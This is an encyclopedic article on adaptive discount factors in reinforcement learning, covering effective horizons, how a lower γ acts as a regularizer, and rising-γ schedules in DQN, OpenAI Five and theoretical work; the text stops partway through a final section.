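# Adaptive discount factors in reinforcement learning

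## What the discount factor does and what a planning horizon is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training improves the policy. Many rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the learning rule needs a way to weigh late rewards against early ones. The usual method is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that is k steps away therefore counts as γ^k.

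In most systems, an engineer sets the discount factor γ before training, typically to 0.99 or 0.995, and keeps it fixed. Adaptive methods change it while the agent learns. Whether that helps depends on what γ does, and γ has more than one effect.

### From rewards to value estimates

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy's (2024) survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes two roles for γ in this sum. It keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends, provided that rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. It also makes earlier rewards worth more, which encourages the agent to finish sooner. With γ = 0.99, for example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, which is the extreme case of myopia, the neglect of consequences beyond a short horizon. Murphy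 also interprets discounting by γ as assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

The agent cannot know the return in advance, so it learns to predict it. A value function V(s) estimates the return from state s under the current policy. An action value Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces these estimates. One way to train the network is to add up the rewards after an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends, but these totals are noisy because they depend on every random event along the way.

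There is a quicker route. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the agent can put its own estimate in place of that later return. After a single step it then has a target, r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Updating a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate is bootstrapping. The gap between the target and the current estimate is the TD error (TD for temporal difference):

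δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A second number between 0 and 1, λ (lambda), sets how much a target relies on observed rewards versus bootstrapping. At λ = 0 the target is the one-step version above, and at λ = 1 it uses observed rewards until the end of the episode.

Many of the agents in this literature have an actor-critic design: the actor is the policy, and the critic is the value function that grades its actions. The actor learns from the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected of the state. A single TD error is already a rough estimate of it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined a whole series of them:

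A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

γ and λ have different effects even though they appear in this formula only as a product, because γ is also part of every δ and sets the scale of the critic's estimates. Schulman and colleagues wanted to maximise the undiscounted total of rewards. A γ below 1 biases the result for that goal even if the critic is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

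### The effective horizon

A discounting agent has no sharp limit on how far ahead it looks, because the weight γ^k on a reward k steps away never reaches zero. Researchers usually summarize its range with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that carry much weight. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Value of a constant reward of 1 | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
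|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

The half-life, ln(½)/ln γ, is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. The second and fourth columns agree because the series 1 + γ + γ² + … sums to 1/(1 − γ).

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) shows that when an agent discounts the past, the most recent m steps account for a share 1 − γ^m of the total weight. The same formula applies to the next m steps when an agent discounts the future. If m is the effective horizon, this share is about 63% for any γ close to 1, so more than a third of the weight lies beyond the horizon. Other definitions give different horizons. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* places the horizon where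 half the weight has accumulated, which for γ = 0.95 is between 13 and 14 steps, compared with 20 by the usual formula.

As the table shows, the same increase in γ lengthens the horizon more when γ is closer to 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 steps, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a change one tenth as large, adds 900. Experimenters who compare several values therefore tend to space them by horizon. Changing γ during training also changes the scale of the values a critic must estimate. If a critic has correctly learned to predict 100 for a steady reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, its prediction is too low by a factor of ten when γ becomes 0.999.

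Converting a horizon from steps to seconds also requires knowing how long a step lasts. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) first chooses the physical horizon T, then sets γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the time between actions. With an action every 10 time units and a horizon of 100 units, γ is 0.9. If the interval between actions is halved, keeping the same horizon requires a γ of 0.95, and credit for a reward must be assigned among twice as many actions.

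### Two forks in the road

Changing γ can change which action is best, even for an agent that predicts every reward perfectly. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two small examples. In both, the agent stands at a fork, and the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately.

In the "trap-jackpot" fork, the right branch gives a reward of 200 four steps later, so its value at the fork is 200γ⁴. The other branch is worth 10, so the agent should go right when γ exceeds the fourth root of 0.05, about 0.47. Above that threshold, the right branch's advantage grows with γ. This is the familiar effect of discounting, in which a higher γ favors larger, later rewards.

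The right branch of the "hazard" fork gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 on successive steps, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². This equals 10 when γ is about 0.28 or 0.72, and the right branch has the higher value only between those two points.

| γ | Left branch | Jackpot branch, 200γ⁴ | Hazard branch, 50γ − 50γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.32 | 8.00 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5.12 | 12.00 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
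| 0.7 | 10 | 48.02 | 10.50 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 81.92 | 8.00 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 200.00 | 0.00 |

At the hazard, a very short-sighted agent goes left because it gives the prize of 50 almost no weight, while a far-sighted agent goes left because the penalty cancels the prize. An agent with a horizon in between gives the prize substantial weight and the penalty noticeably less, so it enters the branch where the rewards add up to zero. Judged by total reward, lengthening a short horizon therefore makes the choice worse before making it better. An adaptive method that gradually raises γ from a small value, or that tests small changes and keeps the ones that help, can run into this drop in total reward.

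### One number, two jobs

γ defines the agent's objective by setting how much later rewards count. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this role from a second one in the learning update, where γ acts as a damping coefficient on bootstrapped estimates.

A smaller γ damps the critic's errors faster because the target r + γV(s′) multiplies any error in V(s′) by γ. If the critic overestimates the next state by 10, the target for the current state is too high by 9 when γ = 0.9 and by 9.9 when γ = 0.99. The current state's estimate then feeds into the target for the state before it, and the error shrinks by the same factor at each step back. After a hundred steps, the error is 0.0003 with γ = 0.9 and 3.7 with γ = 0.99. If every update adds a new error, the total can grow in proportion to the horizon. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that instability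 and overestimated values become more likely as γ approaches 1.

The two jobs conflict. A designer who wants long-term results has a reason to set γ near 1, but an unreliable critic is a reason to set it lower. Practitioners therefore use two discounts. The training discount is the γ in the learning update. The evaluation discount is the γ they use to judge the finished agent, and it is often 1, meaning that they simply add up the rewards. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the evaluation discount its own symbol for this reason.

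Researchers routinely train agents with discounting but evaluate them without it. Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers report undiscounted scores on Atari video games, a standard benchmark, although nearly all the agents train with γ below 1. On MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot tasks, the most common training discount is 0.99, according to *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021). This gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, a tenth of the 1,000 steps that can count toward the score in an episode.

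In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) ran PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on MuJoCo tasks with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, and scored it by undiscounted return. Theory prescribes a discount of 1 for that score, but the best value was always below 1, and using 1 usually lowered performance.

Much simpler agents show the same pattern. Samiei and colleagues trained agents that store one value per state and action in a table, with no neural network, on a 25-by-25 grid. Effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps gave the best results when the task was to collect 40 scattered items within 5,000 steps. The best horizon also depended on the task. Horizons of 32 to 512 steps all worked well for reaching a distant goal among hazards, and 128 was best in a four-room grid with a jackpot that disappears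 after a time limit. These are averages over five runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the differences between tasks are large.

Most adaptive schemes change the training discount, hoping for faster or steadier learning, and leave the evaluation discount fixed. If a method instead scored each candidate γ by its own discounted return, it would push γ upward whenever rewards were positive and downward whenever they were negative, without the agent behaving any better. For example, a steady reward of 1 is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The evaluation discount also affects how good a policy looks. In the hazard fork, the right branch is worth 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and beats the left, but its undiscounted total is zero. Castro recommends that papers state both discounts, and insists that the evaluation discount be the same for all the algorithms being compared.

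### What moves γ

The methods differ mainly in the signal they use to change γ. A preset schedule uses only the amount of training so far. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proposes starting with a low γ and raising it towards its final value as training goes on.

Gradient-based methods instead use a derivative to adjust γ. They treat γ as a meta-parameter, a setting of the learning rule that can itself be adjusted during training. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018), an inner loop makes the ordinary learning updates with the current γ. An outer loop then measures the updated agent on fresh experience, using a fixed reference discount, and computes how a slightly different γ would have changed the result. This derivative, taken through the agent's update, is the meta-gradient, and the outer loop moves γ slightly in the direction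 it indicates.

In another approach, the designer supplies several discount factors, the agent learns with all of them at once, and their weights depend on the results, as in the learned mixture that Samiei and colleagues propose. This approach doesn't require differentiating through the update.

Other rules respond to the state of the agent's knowledge, such as its confidence or the noise in its rewards. In *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026), for example, the agent keeps several value estimates, each with its own fixed γ. It relies mostly on the short-horizon estimates when the actions have nearly equal estimated values, and shifts weight to the long-horizon ones as one action's estimated value rises above the rest. The rule therefore adapts only how much each γ influences the agent's actions.

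Finally, γ can vary with the agent's state, written γ(s). A delayed reward is then multiplied by the γ(s) of each state the agent passes through before reaching it, so one state with a low γ(s) can make every later reward count for almost nothing. Wang and colleagues train a small network to output γ(s) between 0.9 and 0.999, which allows effective horizons from 10 to 1,000 steps within a single task. The categories overlap, since Xu and colleagues also used their meta-gradient to learn a separate γ for each state of a ten-step toy problem. The learned γ was low in states with random rewards and high in states with reliable ones.

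## Why learning with a shorter horizon can give better results

An agent judged on a long horizon can do better when trained on a shorter one, because a lower γ reduces the effect of errors in the value estimates. Tetris gave an early example. A cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) trained Tetris players by approximate value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of each position from the estimated values of the positions that can follow it. With γ = 1, the players cleared about 4,000 lines per game. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, they cleared just over 20,000, although the effective horizon was only six to eight moves.

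Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into two parts. The discount error is the loss from optimizing for the wrong γ, which even a perfect planner would incur, and the approximation error is the loss from inaccurate value estimates. Lowering γ increases the discount error and reduces the approximation error. In the standard bounds, the approximation error grows as the cube of the effective horizon, so a small inaccuracy is enough to favor a shorter horizon. If the evaluation discount is 0.99, a lower training discount improves the combined bound once the error in each round of fitting exceeds about 0.002% of the largest possible value.

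They did not think this fully explained the Tetris result, because the bounds are loose. At γ = 0.999, a standard bound can overstate the true error a thousandfold. Their second explanation was that rewards arrive less often than errors. A Tetris board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four, so a line clears once every 2.5 moves on average, while the value estimates contain errors at every move. Lowering γ therefore removes more accumulated error than reward. This argument applies to rewards that arrive occasionally but steadily. A single reward at the end of a long maze is also sparse, but a short horizon could hide it altogether.

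### A bound with two opposing terms

In Tetris the errors came from a value function too simple to fit every position. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied errors that come from having too little data. Their agent observes the result of each action in each state n times and uses these samples to estimate the probabilities of moving between states. It then computes the policy that is best in this estimated model under the training discount γ. The loss is the amount by which this policy falls short of the best possible one in the real environment, under the evaluation discount γₑ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no larger than

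(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) · R + 2R / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2SA|Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal.

The first term is R times the difference between the two effective horizons. It is zero when γ = γₑ and grows as γ falls, however much data the agent has. The second term comes from errors in the estimated model. It is proportional to 1/√n and to the square of the effective horizon under γ. One factor of the horizon appears because values are larger over a longer horizon, and the other because errors accumulate.

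Suppose a task has 10 states, 2 actions and a largest reward of 1, with γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. For simplicity, assume |Π| equals its maximum of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 at every γ.

| γ | Effective horizon | First term | Second term, n = 1,000 | Total, n = 1,000 | Second term, n = 100,000 | Total, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98.0 | 0.7 | 98.7 | 0.1 | 98.1 |
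| 0.67 | 3 | 97.0 | 1.5 | **98.5** | 0.2 | 97.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90.0 | 16.5 | 106.5 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 66.7 | 183.4 | 250.0 | 18.3 | **85.0** |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0 | 1,650.2 | 1,650.2 | 165.0 | 165.0 |

The horizon that minimizes the bound grows with the amount of data, from about 3 steps with 1,000 samples per state-action pair to about 30 steps with 100,000.

These totals are poor predictions of the actual loss. An agent that earns at most 1 per step can never lose more than 100 at this evaluation discount, so a guarantee of 98.5 is barely tighter than that maximum. The totals are useful for showing the direction in which the best γ moves.

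### More candidate policies, more overfitting

|Π| also depends on γ. Jiang and colleagues hold the rewards fixed and ask which policies could be optimal if the environment's transitions were allowed to be anything at all. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties: take the action with the highest immediate reward. Errors in the estimated transitions then do no harm, because the agent never uses them.

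Raising γ can only add policies to this set. To prove it, Jiang and colleagues take an environment where some policy is optimal at a low γ and slow it down, so that the agent often stays where it is. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the agent must stay put with probability 0.91 at each step. Every policy's value at the higher γ is then exactly ten times its old value, so the same policy is still optimal. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies, unless every state offers the same top reward. In the ten-state example, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

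A larger set of candidate policies increases the risk of overfitting, because with few samples, some policy is likely to look best by chance. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in random ten-state tasks. As γ rose, the chosen policy kept improving in the estimated model, but its performance in the real environment first improved and then declined.

Their main experiment used 1,000 such tasks with an evaluation discount of 0.99. For each task they generated 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories) and looked for the γ with the lowest loss. The average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed far below 0.99. The relationship also held within almost every task.

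A shorter planning horizon can also help when computation is limited. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a planner that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on a benchmark called RockSample. UCT had an exact simulator but too little time to explore it fully. An intermediate search depth always gave the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

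Jiang and colleagues also choose γ by cross-validation. The agent builds a model from two thirds of its data, computes a policy for each candidate γ, and scores the policies in a second model built from the remaining third. It repeats this with each third held out in turn. Over 10,000 random tasks, this method came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, while fixed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did worse at some data sizes. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model built from a small held-out set is biased and can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

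An agent can also use knowledge from outside the current task. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) reproduced the loss curves on a random ten-state task and then mixed accurate prior knowledge into the estimated model. Giving this prior more weight lowered the loss and lengthened the best horizon, without additional samples. An agent that has already learned related tasks can therefore start a new one with a higher γ.

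### Discounting as a hidden penalty

Regularization is a general method in machine learning for reducing overfitting, in which a model follows its data too closely. A common form, the L2 penalty, adds the squared size of the model's parameters to the error that training minimizes. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* proves that lowering γ in TD learning is equivalent to adding a penalty of this kind.

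The proof only rearranges the update. With learning rate α, one step of TD learning changes the value estimate in proportion to

α(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) = α(γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s) ]

The first three terms in the square brackets form an ordinary TD error at the evaluation discount, with the rewards scaled up. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, as a penalty of ((γₑ − γ)/2γ) · V(s)² would. If γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards grow by 10%, the learning rate falls by 9%, and the last term subtracts 0.1 · V(s) from the TD error. Training with the lower γ therefore produces the same sequence of estimates as training with the higher one plus this penalty, once the rewards and learning rate are rescaled.

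The researchers compared a lower γ with an ordinary L2 penalty on 1,000 random grid worlds of 16 squares. The two gave similar gains, and with TD learning the gains were largest when data were scarce. Both helped more when the data covered the states evenly. They also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment, because a short sample then represented the environment badly.

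In experiments on MuJoCo robot tasks, an actor-critic algorithm trained for at most 200,000 steps and was scored by its total undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally worked better with fewer steps. Results varied widely between tasks, and neither a lower γ nor an L2 penalty was consistently the better regularizer.

### One γ for unevenly known actions

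The penalty falls mostly on the states that appear most often in the data, because each update applies it to the state the agent has just visited. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in agents that plan with an estimated model.

Lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ provably gives the same policy as keeping γₑ and altering the model. At each step in the altered model, the agent jumps with probability ε = (γₑ − γ)/γₑ to a random state, drawn from a distribution that does not depend on its current state or action. The possible jump adds the same constant to the value of every action in every state, so it cannot change which action is best.

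The agent would also get this altered model by adding imaginary observations to its data. Statisticians routinely do this to express a prior belief, but they normally add a fixed number, which real data soon outweigh. Lowering γ instead adds imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it adds one for every ten real observations, so an action tried 10 times gets 1 and an action tried 1,000 times gets 100. Both estimates move 9% of the way towards the shared distribution, although the one based on 1,000 tries hardly needs correcting.

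Rathnam and colleagues propose choosing ε separately for each state-action pair, to minimize the expected squared error of its estimated transitions. They use ε = K/(K + N), where N is the number of observations and K depends on how random the transition is. In a ten-state task, an action that leads to either of two states with equal probability has K = 1.25, so ε is 11% after 10 observations and about 0.1% after 1,000. A fully predictable action has K = 0 and needs no correction. Because the true probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate K from the same data.

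Experiments confirmed that a lower γ and a uniform prior of fixed size give identical results when every state-action pair has the same amount of data. Drawing starting states and actions at random made the counts mildly uneven, and the fixed prior then had clearly lower losses on random ten-state tasks and on River Swim, a six-state task in which the agent must swim upstream to reach the larger reward. On a set of grid worlds, the two were about equal. Without any tuning, the pair-by-pair method came close to or beat the best result from a single tuned setting. It also did well in a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumors, where a badly chosen global setting raised the loss considerably.

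The local method worked only for agents with a transition model. Rathnam and colleagues also built a version that adjusts action values directly, but it did worse than a single global setting. It trailed the model-based methods even when given the true action values for calculating ε. Minimizing the error of each value separately tended to push ε to 0 or 1, whereas a good policy depends on how the values compare. This failure matters because most deep reinforcement learning agents have no transition model.

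### Learning from a fixed data set

An offline agent learns only from recorded experience, so it cannot try an action to check its estimate. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a lower γ can help such an agent in two ways.

The first is the regularization already described. Their bound has the same first term as that of Jiang and colleagues, and its second term again shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. The second term also includes a coverage coefficient, which measures how poorly the recorded actions represent those the best policy would take. Quadrupling this coefficient weakens the guarantee about as much as discarding three quarters of the data. A large data set with poor coverage may therefore still need a low γ.

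The second is pessimism. Offline agents tend to overestimate actions that are rare in the data, so designers often make them assume the worst about whatever is uncertain. Hu and colleagues prove that multiplying γ by 1 − ε gives the policy with the best worst-case result over a set of models. In each model, the agent jumps with probability ε to a state drawn from an arbitrary distribution, and the worst case is the most damaging distribution. The proof by Rathnam and colleagues uses the same random jump, but not the worst-case distribution. If ε shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, lowering γ alone guarantees a bound on the loss.

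This pessimism is the same for every action, however well the data cover it. That fits the conditions under which Hu and colleagues recommend using it, which are a large data set with good coverage and an algorithm with no other form of pessimism. For data sets that are small or have poor coverage, they recommend adding a lower γ as a regularizer to a method that is already pessimistic. The choice of γ mattered in both situations in their experiments, which used small tasks and D4RL, a standard collection of offline robot-control and navigation data.

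### When there is little to gain from looking ahead

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) qualify the link between γ and data in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, arguing that the earlier bounds are loose because they ignore the structure of the task. They build on *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), which considered agents with an accurate model. Their bound includes how much an action can change where the agent goes next and how much values differ between states. If actions have no influence on later states, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing, whereas the first term in the bound of Jiang and colleagues would still be 99 in the example above.

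Lefebvre and Durand then consider agents that cannot fully observe their state. They generated 10,000 random ten-state tasks and grouped the states so that the agent could not distinguish between states in the same group. For each task, they computed the γ above which the optimal policy stops changing. This threshold tended to fall as the groups became larger. When the agent could not distinguish any of the states, γ = 0 was already optimal, so a longer horizon would not have improved the policy however much data the agent had.

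They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five values of γ from 0 to 0.98 and ten agents for each setting. With exact sensors, 0.98 was best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no value worked. The results show that noisy observations can reverse the usual preference for a long horizon, but one simple task and five widely spaced values aren't enough to locate the best γ.

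### What an adaptive discount should respond to

These results support using a short horizon while the agent's estimates are poor and a longer one as they improve. The number of training steps only roughly tracks this improvement. An agent that repeats the same few experiences for a million steps has learned little about the rest of its environment. With good prior knowledge, an agent may learn well with a high γ from the start. How quickly to raise γ is a separate question that matters most for preset schedules.

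The case for varying γ from state to state is less direct. Wang and colleagues argue that noise and the reliability of transitions differ between states, so any single γ is a compromise. The results of Rathnam and colleagues support local regularization, but they point out that their method is not equivalent to using a separate discount for each state-action pair. When ε differs between pairs, the random jump no longer adds the same constant everywhere, so leaving it out can change which action looks best. A learned γ(s) therefore needs separate evidence.

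The bounds also assume the data is given, but an agent that explores collects its own. If its horizon is too short, it may never find the distant reward that would show that it needs a longer one.

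## Raising the discount factor on a schedule, and the cost of a moving target

The simplest way to adapt γ is to raise it on a schedule fixed before training, as Prokhorov and Wunsch suggested in 1997 in work on adaptive critics, an early family of neural-network controllers. A schedule needs almost no extra code. However, every change in γ makes the critic's existing estimates wrong. All adaptive schemes share this problem, but it is easiest to see with a schedule.

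### Five Atari games

In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst tested a rising γ on the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns action values for Atari games from the pixels on the screen. After every 250,000 steps they applied the rule

γ ← 1 − 0.98(1 − γ)

Each application of the rule shrinks the distance between γ and 1 by 2%, so the effective horizon grows by about 2%. Over 20 million steps the rule runs 80 times and the horizon grows fivefold, from about 20 steps (γ ≈ 0.95) to 100 (γ = 0.99). The increases in γ get smaller, from 0.001 at the first application to 0.0002 at the last.

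The comparison agent kept γ at 0.99 throughout. Each version played each game in five training runs with different random seeds. A run's score is the highest average it reached in any regular evaluation.

| Game | Fixed γ, mean | Fixed γ, range | Rising γ, mean | Rising γ, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 7,527–8,262 | 13,031 | 12,828–13,351 |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 2,941–4,774 | 6,095 | 2,570–11,717 |
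| Enduro | 846 | 777–950 | 996 | 929–1,099 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 8,379–9,201 | 9,741 | 9,011–10,389 |
| Breakout | 363 | 346–374 | 356 | 351–362 |

The gain is clear in Q-bert, where the worst run with a rising γ beat the best run with a fixed γ. Enduro and Beam Rider show smaller gains with some overlap between runs, and Breakout shows no gain. The Seaquest average is misleading because two runs with a rising γ scored above 11,000, while the other three ended between 2,570 and 2,583, lower than every run with a fixed γ. The schedule made the outcome in Seaquest depend far more on the seed, although François-Lavet and colleagues write that it makes training more robust to the network's initial weights.

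Longer runs of 50 million steps suggest that much of the schedule's benefit was faster learning. In Q-bert, the fixed-γ agent reached 12,958, against 13,997 with the schedule, so the schedule's lead shrank from 64% to 8%. In Seaquest, the schedule alone gave no gain (6,016 against 6,150). The score rose to 16,124 only when the researchers also changed the learning rate, starting at twice DQN's usual value and cutting it by 2% every 250,000 steps. This combination had the best score in all six games tested. But they did not test the changing learning rate with a fixed γ, so it may account for most of the improvement.

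The 50-million-step scores are also reported without the number of seeds. The fixed-γ score for Enduro is 817 at 50 million steps, lower than the average of 846 at 20 million. A best-so-far score cannot fall with more training, so the two figures must come from different sets of runs.

When the researchers let γ keep rising past 0.99 in Q-bert and Seaquest, scores dropped severely and the estimated values became far too high. DQN is prone to overestimation because its target uses the highest of several noisy action values, which is often too high by chance. With γ close to 1, almost all of that excess passes into the next estimate. The rule would produce a horizon of about 1,100 steps if left to run for 50 million training steps.

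Reduced exploration may also explain the low Seaquest scores. François-Lavet and colleagues argue that a low γ makes an agent's policy steadier, so it makes fewer of the mistakes that sometimes lead to discoveries. They illustrate this with a single Seaquest agent, which kept getting the same poor score and never reached some parts of the game until they raised its share of random actions.

### OpenAI Five

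The best-known use of a rising γ is OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the agent acts every 0.133 seconds, so each game has roughly 20,000 steps. OpenAI reported in 2018 that it had gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, which it said increased the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. The effective horizon grew from 500 steps (about 67 seconds) to 3,333 steps (more than seven minutes).

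*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a still higher discount factor, 1 − 1/6300, which gives a horizon of 14 minutes. The gradients that trained the network's memory reached back only 16 steps, about two seconds, so the agent could learn about consequences minutes away only through the critic's estimates.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993) and continued its training with several different horizons, including the original as a control. Its win rate against the agent they started from rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. The abrupt increase therefore did not ruin what the agent had already learned.

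The test doesn't show that annealing γ was a good idea, because there was no comparison with an agent trained at γ = 0.9997 from the start. Berner and colleagues expected only highly skilled agents to plan over long horizons, which is a reason to start with a low γ, but they did not test this expectation. They also say they settled many details of the system without full ablations, which are experiments that remove one component and measure the difference. Over ten months they changed the network's size, its inputs and the version of the game, so the effect of γ cannot be isolated from the final result.

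OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment and stopped before its horizon had reached OpenAI Five's final setting. Rerun still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The last stretch of annealing was evidently not necessary for that level of play, although Rerun had the advantage of using the finished design from the start.

### How fast the horizon should grow

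Neither of these schedules came from a theory of how fast γ should rise. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, derive a rate for an agent that learns from a single stream of experience with no episodes and no known end. The agent keeps a table of action values for a limited set of agent states, which summarize its history, and aims to maximize long-run average reward.

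Their measure of failure is regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short of a reference policy. For an agent with a fixed horizon τ, the bound on regret after t steps has two main parts. The cost of learning grows in proportion to τ^(3/2) · √t, because long-horizon values are harder to estimate. The cost of being short-sighted grows in proportion to t/τ. The two are equal when τ^(5/2) = √t, which gives

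τ = t^(1/5)

This is extremely slow. The agent reaches a horizon of 10 after 100,000 steps and a horizon of 100 only after 10 billion. At 20 million steps, when DQN's schedule had reached 100, this one would be at 29. Dong and colleagues say the rate may be "onerously slow" and doubt that it is the best achievable. They conjecture that in some environments any agent needs about τ³ steps to plan well over a horizon of τ. A horizon growing at that rate would be about 270 at 20 million steps. These comparisons ignore constant factors, which could be large, so they don't establish whether 100 was too long. Whatever those factors are, a horizon that grows by 2% at regular intervals will eventually exceed any power of t, so a rule like the one for DQN needs a ceiling.

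Dong and colleagues tried their agent on a simulated service desk. Each customer pays $1, and fast service costs $0.50 per step. Slow service is free but damages the desk's reputation, because the chance of a new arrival depends on the longest wait among the last dozen customers. Always serving fast earns the most, $0.50 per step. Simpler agents that start with slow service never switch, because they do not account for how current speed affects later arrivals. The growing-horizon agent learned to do better, but the version with the proven guarantee took a very long time. A smoother version improved much sooner with the same t^(1/5) growth. It used a horizon 1.5 times as long, a much smaller bonus for rarely tried actions, and no periodic forgetting of old data, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

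Khetarpal and colleagues base the discount factor on a measure of how much the agent has learned, for which time is only a proxy. Their agent faces a series of related tasks and carries over what it learns about their transitions. With 15 closely related ten-state tasks, and five samples of each state-action pair per task, the best γ rose from below 0.5 in the early tasks to above 0.7 in the later ones. When the tasks had little in common, the best γ stayed near 0.5 however many the agent had seen, so a schedule based only on the number of tasks would have lengthened the horizon needlessly.

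They propose two schedules. The first keeps the formula γ = 1 − 1/T^(1/5) from Dong and colleagues, but T is now an effective sample size, which gives more weight to earlier tasks when they resemble the current one. The second starts from their own bound on the loss. Apart from a constant, the bound depends on γ as

−1/(1 − γ) + Cγ/(1 − γ)²

where C shrinks as data accumulates. Setting the derivative to zero gives γ = (1 − C)/(1 + C), which is 0.25 when C = 0.6 and rises towards 1 as C falls. Because the bound is loose, they add a constant between 0.25 and 0.5, chosen by hand.

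Over 600 runs, both schedules did far better than planning at the evaluation discount of 0.99. The first performed about as well as the best single γ chosen in hindsight, and overtook it as more tasks arrived. The second beat the best single γ and came close to the performance of the best γ for each task. This result somewhat overstates how well the second schedule works, because the researchers chose its added constant to minimize loss in the same kind of task. Both schedules also depend on a simulator that samples every action equally often, which an exploring agent doesn't have.

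### The critic has to catch up

This theory is about which γ is best at a given moment, not the difficulty of changing γ during learning. Values grow with the horizon, and Dong and colleagues extend this rule beyond constant rewards: the value of any state under a policy equals the policy's average reward times 1/(1 − γ), to within a constant that does not depend on γ.

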